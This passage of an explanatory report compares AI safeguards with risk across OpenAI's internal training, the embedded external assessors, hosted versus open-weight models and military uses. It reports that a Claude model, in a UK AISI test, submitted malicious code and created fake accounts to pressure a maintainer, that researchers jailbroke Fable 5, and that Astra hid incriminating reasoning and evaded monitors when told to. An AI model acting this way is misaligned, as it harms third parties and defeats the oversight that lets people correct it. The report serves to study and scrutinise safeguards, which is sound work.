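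Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the next major change in October. OpenAI's November account then set out different safeguards for three stages:

- During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers around them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.
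- During internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether models behave as intended and monitors them closely.
- After release, safeguards also have to deal with misuse by customers.

A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much faster than the response times it set in August, but it doesn't include the time it takes somebody to notice the problem and give the order.

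A model is easier to isolate during research than during internal deployment. Employees want a model that can read their code, use company systems and often search the internet, and each connection gives the model access to something it could damage. As a model moves from training to everyday use by staff, safety depends less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

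Outside testers can make similar mistakes. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, states that no harm resulted.

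The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked about it separately. Its apparent understanding of the harm was not a reliable safeguard. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have been reacting to the test rather than behaving better in general.

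In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The model was responsible for the deception in that nobody had asked for it, but the testers had also given it a route to real people. Measuring a model's hacking ability may require turning off its cyber safeguards, but connecting it to the open internet at the same time removes a second layer of protection.

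### An inverse pattern and a lag

Before July, OpenAI did have weaker safeguards in a riskier setting for one kind of harm, a model attacking other systems without being asked to. Customers using ChatGPT had a model with several protections against breaking into other systems. OpenAI's own hacking tests carried more inherent risk of such an attack. They told models of similar scale to exploit software and left out most of those protections, although they did use a sandbox.

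OpenAI monitored many of its advanced training runs and most use of coding agents, so this conclusion does not extend to all of its internal work. There is also no evidence that it guarded less dangerous internal work better. The comparison with ChatGPT holds only for the risk of each run of the model. ChatGPT has so many users that its total risk, especially from misuse, could still be greater.

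OpenAI expected trouble in training and everyday staff use, so it watched models more closely there than in tests. That looked sensible by its own estimates of risk, but those estimates, like those of Gujarat's pollution board, were only a rough guide to the real danger.

OpenAI also added safeguards only after problems had occurred. It began monitoring its long-running model after that model misbehaved, added monitoring to its tests after the July incident, and cut off internet access in training after further trouble in September. By August its written requirements did increase with risk, and were strictest for Astra and for work related to hacking. Each correction seems to have been an improvement. By OpenAI's account, the September failure involved only limited internet access, so the new safeguards may have contained it.

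Incidents do damage as well as reveal gaps, though, and each new model may fail in a way that earlier ones did not. If the newest models are also the most dangerous, a company that adds safeguards after each failure will repeatedly have its weakest protection where the risk is highest, even though each model's protection would improve over time.

This judgement rests mostly on what one company, OpenAI, disclosed about itself. CrowdStrike, an outside security company, helped to check OpenAI's findings, and METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. But other companies may have monitored their tests better, or had similar failures without noticing them.

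### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which originated much earlier in development. Outside testers might never have received the main model involved, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

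On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its work from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Organisation | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their controls during training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
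| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessments cover much of the work that outsiders could not see before. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's tests, which could reveal whether OpenAI is looking for the wrong problems. METR can examine records from OpenAI's monitors and search for failures the monitors missed. Both reviews could correct OpenAI's estimates of risk, which is where its earlier safeguards went wrong.

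The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

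That restriction could keep assessors from seeing the kind of information that mattered in July. One team had seen the early signs, but the people handling the later outage did not understand their importance. An assessor who could read internal messages or talk freely to both teams would have had a better chance of connecting those signs to the outage. OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

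OpenAI also has some control over what the assessors publish. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

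Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe these limits an essential part of the agreement. Apollo used that right less than three weeks after the announcement, when it said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

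The assessors are in a better position than Gujarat's old pollution auditors because they have agreed in advance to publish findings and can explain what they were unable to check. But OpenAI still chose them and has to agree to what they examine. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

The assessors' first assignments also follow OpenAI's existing view of which work is most dangerous. METR will examine the largest training run, although the worst known failure reached its most serious point in a test that OpenAI hadn't thought to monitor. OpenAI could give assessors a complete list of its training runs, tests and internal deployments and let them choose some at random to examine. They would then have a chance of finding unmonitored work before a model causes an incident during it.

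## Hosted models and models anyone can download

Outsiders can test the safeguards on released models, so the evidence about them depends less on what companies disclose. How much a company can do to prevent misuse depends on how people access the model. A *hosted* model runs on computers its provider controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The provider can monitor those requests, block some of them, ban users and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it privately, and its developer then can't do any of these things.

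Most of the recent evidence concerns hacking. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal exploit them or help the software's owner fix them, so a company can't simply block everything to do with security.

### Stricter limits on stronger models

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software before other models caught up. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

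On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable 5 and what it answers. If they detect a potentially dangerous hacking task, they block it, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Some requests about biology and chemistry are handled the same way, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers more cautious than in any earlier launch, so they block many requests that are probably harmless. Even so, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8, CMOtech UK reports.

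Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both versions. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks ordinary coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

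The episode shows why a broken safeguard doesn't always add much risk. The added risk depends on how much more an attacker can do with the model than with tools already available. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks that takes this into account. By that standard, safeguards matter most on the most capable model, and less once an unguarded model can do the same things.

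OpenAI also tightened its safeguards for its strongest model. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, and says the company delayed its release to strengthen protections. In OpenAI's tests with hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk. The version for ordinary customers refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks", according to Fortune (2026).

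A model that refuses more harmful requests can still do more harm if its answers are more dangerous. On OpenAI's test, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for Sol. Astra would still do more harm if each of its answers could do more than about five times as much damage as one of Sol's. These percentages don't measure coverage, because refusals are only one layer of safeguards and OpenAI chose difficult requests for the test, but they suggest that coverage against misuse rose with capability.

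The evidence is more mixed for harm that nobody asked the model to cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors Astra whenever it uses software tools for customers, and that Astra respects security limits better than Sol. But Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

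### Fewer limits for vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI give selected users fewer restrictions on their strongest hacking models. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety document, reports that classifiers monitored Glasswing partners' use of Mythos Preview but did not block misuse. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

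Choosing users carefully is also a safeguard, so the version that can do the most damage doesn't necessarily have the weakest safeguards, even though it has the fewest limits. Suppose a company releases a model to 10 million people, and one in 10,000 wants to use it for an attack. If safeguards stop 99% of those 1,000 attackers, 10 succeed. If the company instead gives an unrestricted version to 5,000 vetted people, and only one of them is an attacker, one succeeds.

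The calculation changes if vetting is poor or accounts are easy to steal. If criminals got hold of 20 of the vetted accounts, 21 attackers would have the unrestricted model, which is more than the number who succeeded with the public version. Tests of how often a model refuses can't detect this weakness. Vetting also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's hacking test in July.

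Trusted access still seems better than giving everyone the same restricted model, because defenders often have to look for flaws in the same way attackers do before they can fix them. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by September. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's ordinary safeguards may interrupt legitimate security work. But organisations outside these programmes get less help, although they may face the same attackers. A large bank is probably more likely to get access than a small hospital with one IT technician.

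### Whether more capable models are harder to misuse

The best evidence on how safeguards vary between companies comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI's experts tried to make models answer requests that the developers had forbidden. They found a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested. AISI therefore also measures how long it takes to find one.

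| Comparison | Time experts needed |
|---|---|
| Biological misuse, earlier of two leading models | 10 minutes |
| Biological misuse, the other model, released six months later | Over 7 hours |

That is a large improvement, but not every company made it. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

Protection also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's results, the speaker said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies may work harder to prevent biological misuse because an engineered disease could kill so many people, which would sensibly match safeguards to severity. Another reason, AISI suggests, is that some types of misuse resemble few legitimate uses. Hardly any customers need help with a dangerous pathogen, but blocking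 all questions about software flaws would annoy many programmers.

AISI also checked whether more capable models had better safeguards. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

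Across the market in 2025, then, riskier models seem to have had safeguards only about as strong as those on less risky ones. GPQA scores are only a rough guide to danger, though, because a model can be good at chemistry questions and poor at hacking. The result also predates Fable 5 and Astra, whose extra safeguards may have strengthened the link between capability and protection.

Even the best safeguards can fail against a persistent attacker. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, because 1 − 0.93^10 is roughly 0.5. A test that allowed one attempt would make the same safeguards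 look very strong. A hosted model's provider may notice failed attempts and suspend the account, but no provider monitors attempts on a model that an attacker runs privately.

### After the weights are public

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training easily. They can also run the model without any monitoring. If somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded the way Anthropic fixed Fable 5.

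In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that safeguards had barely hindered its hacking tests of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights became public. CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

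GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese models CAISI had tested.

The next version, GLM-5.3, was much better at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on the guarded Claude models in the study. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs some caution. But the government tests of other open-weight models also found weak safeguards against use for hacking.

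These models are less capable than the best hosted ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, down from six to 10 months for models it tested in 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has started to widen.

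Fasano and colleagues likened GLM-5.3's abilities to those of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI's estimate suggests GLM-5.3 may be somewhat weaker. If the lag Epoch estimates is measured from August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model matches the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models in a simulated attack on a company network, completing 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with their 28.5.

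An open-weight model can be months behind the best models and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for two older Claude models.

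### Leaving out dangerous material

If users can remove safeguards from a finished model, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed hacking material from the model's training data and practice tasks while trying to preserve its general programming skills.

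On Moonshot's own hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% with filtering and 90.5% without it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 percentage points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is still much better at hacking than the model it replaced.

Users may also be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models reduced their dangerous abilities without much harm to useful ones, but that the effect might not survive further training by users. Protein models work differently from Kimi, so the result may not apply exactly. Filtering probably still protects better than refusal training alone, because an attacker has to teach the model what was filtered out instead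 of just removing a refusal.

InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters story, reports that Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the absolute limit of hacking ability. That standard is a sensible minimum, but it compares the new model with the most capable models anywhere, including hosted ones with strong safeguards. An open-weight model could stay below that limit and still give most attackers a better tool than they had before.

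### The case for open weights

Open weights let researchers study a model without its developer's permission. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. But outside assessors at OpenAI can examine only what the company agrees to show them.

Open-weight models can also help defenders when hosted ones refuse. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American models had blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai has since offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws, and Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software.

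Open-weight models also have advantages in privacy and reliability. A hospital could run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and nobody could withdraw the model. When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks.

Some supporters of open models distrust the companies that warn about these models. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* criticises the story that open models are the danger and guarded commercial models are the defence. Companies that sell hosted models do gain if customers or governments believe that story. But AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models, also found that safeguards did little to stop open-weight models from helping with hacking.

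*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) raised a different objection in June, that restricting the best models is pointless if similar ones will soon be free. AISI thinks a delay is still useful because defenders can fix flaws and prepare before attackers get the same abilities. The flaws found through Glasswing support AISI's view. But a six-month lag helps only if organisations install the fixes, and many are slow to update their software.

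The case for open weights is strong for most models, but weaker for those that give attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere. A provider can restrict a hosted model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but Z.ai has acknowledged that it can't control how people use or change GLM-5.3 once the weights are public.

### How many attackers use each model

A risk score has to take account of how many people would misuse a model as well as how much damage each of them could do:

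*inherent risk from misuse = number of attackers × expected harm from each*

The number of users is a poor proxy for the number of attackers, and a model that anyone can download may have few users. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face a month after its release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same stage. Download counts don't measure the number of users either, because one copy can serve thousands of people.

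Many people also use open-weight models through hosting companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. A hosting company can monitor its customers and block harmful requests, so some use of open-weight models is safeguarded. But attackers who want to avoid monitoring can run the model themselves.

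Attackers can switch models, which makes the risk gradient harder to measure. In the invented example below, 1,500 attackers give up on a well-guarded hosted model and download a weaker one.

| Model | Attackers | Harm from each | Inherent risk | Coverage | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, before switching | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 0.95 | 1,000 |
| Open-weight, before switching | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1,800 |
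| Hosted, after switching | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.95 | 250 |
| Open-weight, after switching | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.1 | 7,200 |

Before attackers switch models, the hosted model has the higher inherent risk and the better safeguards. Afterwards, the open-weight model has the higher inherent risk and the worse safeguards, which is an inverse pattern, although neither model has changed. The hosted model's safeguards have moved risk to the open-weight model, much as monitoring moves pollution to unmonitored days. They are still worth having, because the total harm left would be 21,800 without them, compared with 7,450 after the attackers switch.

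The weakest safeguards against misuse are on open-weight models that are roughly half a year behind the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their strongest models stricter public limits than earlier ones. Any one attacker could do less harm with those open-weight models, but the total harm could be greater if enough attackers use them. Download and token figures don't measure how many attackers use each type of model, so they can't show which type carries more risk overall.

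## Military and security uses

Some of the most dangerous uses of AI are military, such as choosing what to bomb. The main AI laws exempt these uses. Other rules cover them, but governments keep secret much of the evidence about how well those rules work.

### What AI law leaves out

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI that organisations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. An intelligence agency's face-matching software can be exempt, while police who use the same product to investigate burglaries must follow the Act. According to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, national security and public security are hard to tell apart, so an agency may have some choice over which rules it faces.

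The US rules for federal agencies have a similar exemption. The federal inventory also omits military and intelligence uses, so any oversight gap calculated from it excludes the risk from those uses.

The EU's main reason for exempting military AI is that its treaties leave national security to each member state. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the law's preamble, adds that military operations are subject to public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework". Secrecy is another reason. If an army published the error rate of its target-recognition software, its enemies could learn how to hide from it.

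The US government also stresses urgency. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for drones and other unmanned weapons to start operating by October 2027.

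These are good reasons for having different rules, but not for having none. Secrecy justifies hiding test results from the public, but not from an inspector with security clearance. The limits on the EU's powers explain why it doesn't regulate the French army's AI, but France could still regulate it under its own laws.

### What applies instead

The law of armed conflict applies whatever software an army uses. Commanders may attack only military targets, and must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. They must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Many countries, including the United States, also have lawyers review new weapons before adopting them. But these rules mostly govern how people fight, and they don't set a required error rate for targeting software. The military that carried out an attack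 is also usually the first to investigate a possible violation.

The Pentagon has a more specific policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained that the original 2012 version neither banned such weapons nor required a "human in the loop". Before it could be developed, a weapon had to pass a very demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption, as cyber weapons did. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 revision did not radically change this policy, and called the revision an inadequate response to the dangers.

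As written, the directive gives riskier weapons stronger safeguards, because a weapon that picks its own targets goes through a review that most other weapons don't. But the Pentagon declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a dangerous weapon.

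The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon may also miss an important risk, because it excludes software that recommends targets to a person, even if that software influences a thousand strikes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software used to find and select targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed revision could shorten testing or make it harder for commanders to exercise judgement over the use of force. NSPM-11 calls for "rigorous" testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails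 on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service.

NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security and gave officials 90 days to write new rules for national security systems. Those rules should follow the ones for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate and include reporting requirements. They could eventually narrow the exemption considerably, depending on what officials consider appropriate.

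The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office, oversees trials of weapons in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half of its staff, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cuts don't show that weapons went untested. But the services want the weapons they are testing, and fewer independent staff now check their results.

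### A commercial model and its military version

Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the safeguards for the military differ from those for Anthropic's ordinary customers.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
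|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene |
| Anthropic's rules on use | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, allowing uses such as offensive hacking |

Anthropic can't see Claude Gov's risk scores or the military's prompts, and it can't change a model or shut it down after delivery. For Anthropic, Claude Gov is therefore rather like an open-weight model, although the Pentagon can still monitor its own staff.

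If military work is inherently riskier than ordinary office work, Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker where the risk is higher. There is a sensible reason for this, since a model that refused to discuss weapons would be of little use to an intelligence analyst. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts.

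The Pentagon also adds safeguards that an ordinary customer might not have. Before the department approves a new Claude model for operations, it and its cloud providers test the model themselves, comparing its answers with those of humans and with a baseline. These tests could make up for the weaker monitoring, but they can't catch everything that goes wrong once the model is in use.

### Maven and the war on Iran

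Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, combines satellite images with other intelligence and suggests targets to military staff. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how carefully people checked each one. Planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. If 10 officers shared the checking and each worked for 12 hours, they would have had about seven minutes per target, while 100 officers would have had 72 minutes.

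Faster targeting can increase total harm even if accuracy improves. Suppose an army strikes 250 targets a day and 2% are mistakes, which makes five wrong strikes a day. New software halves the error rate to 1% but lets the army strike 1,000 targets a day. The army now makes 10 wrong strikes a day, and its officers have four times as many targets to check.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newsweek reports that about 120 of the dead were children.

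The cause is much less certain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Press reports quoting US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's investigation and adds staff cuts to the list. Its headline goes further than the article, which describes over-reliance on AI as one of several contributing factors.

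Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir and its critics could both be partly right. If a military database still listed the building as a barracks years after it had become a school, software that recommended it as a target would have worked as designed, and a human analyst using the same database might have made the same mistake. The AI could still have contributed if officers trusted its recommendation and didn't look for newer images, or if it produced targets faster than they could check them.

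A human probably approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed so, though this was his own view and not the finding of an investigation. The US military has said that people make the final decisions when it uses AI in the conflict, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But human approval protects civilians only if the person approving the strike has the time and information to notice a mistake.

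Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. His answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic can't see how the military uses its models.

The Pentagon has evidence that could settle much of this. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who were involved, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November.

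The strike shows that whatever safeguards were in place failed at least once, but it doesn't show that an AI error caused the deaths or that Maven had weaker safeguards than the Pentagon's less dangerous AI.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic have also fought over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked it to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

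Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that it should decide which lawful uses of its tools were safe, and that no company should have a veto over military operations. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". His officials also worried that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore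 disagreed more about whether a supplier could forbid those uses than about the uses themselves.

On 27 February, the day before the war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached opposite conclusions under different laws.

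In August, the California court ruled mainly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain designation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the court found "ample support" for it.

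The appeals court thought that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

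The disputed limits were weak safeguards because they existed only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and might never have found out if the military had broken them. A written ban can still restrain officials who intend to follow it, but losing one probably matters less than losing a good test or a working monitor.

NSPM-11 now requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or make major changes to it without approval. Troops could die if a supplier switched off a model during a battle. But under the same rule, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't simply withdraw the model, as it could with a hosted one, so the military itself has to be able to stop it.

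### What an inspector would need to record

It is well documented that AI law exempts military AI, but not that military AI lacks safeguards. The Pentagon tests models, reviews weapons and has people approve strikes. Outsiders can't see how much these safeguards reduce risk, so they can't tell whether safeguards get stronger or weaker as military uses become more dangerous.

An inspector with security clearance could find out. The Pentagon's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office both have staff with access to classified information, so this wouldn't require a new agency. For each deployment, the inspector would need to record:

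- what the AI does, including software that only recommends targets, and how much harm it could do without safeguards
- which tests and legal reviews it passed before use, and who granted any exemptions
- how many recommendations each officer received in a day, how long the officer spent on them, and how many the officer rejected
- how old the intelligence behind each recommendation was
- whether anyone raised a warning, and what happened to it
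- how many civilians each strike killed, compared with the number planners expected

A low rejection rate would be hard to interpret alone. If officers approve 998 of 1,000 recommendations, the software may be excellent or the officers may not be checking. An inspector could find out whether they are checking by planting errors in a training exercise. The exercise should run at wartime speed, because officers who have an hour per target may catch errors they would miss in five minutes.

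For comparison, the inspector would have to examine a random sample of low-risk military AI, such as software that orders spare parts. To avoid helping an enemy, the inspector could publish the results by level of risk without naming a weapon or a target. If 90% of low-risk deployments had passed independent testing but only 60% of high-risk ones had, Congress and the public could still see the gap.

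## AI in hospitals and prescribing

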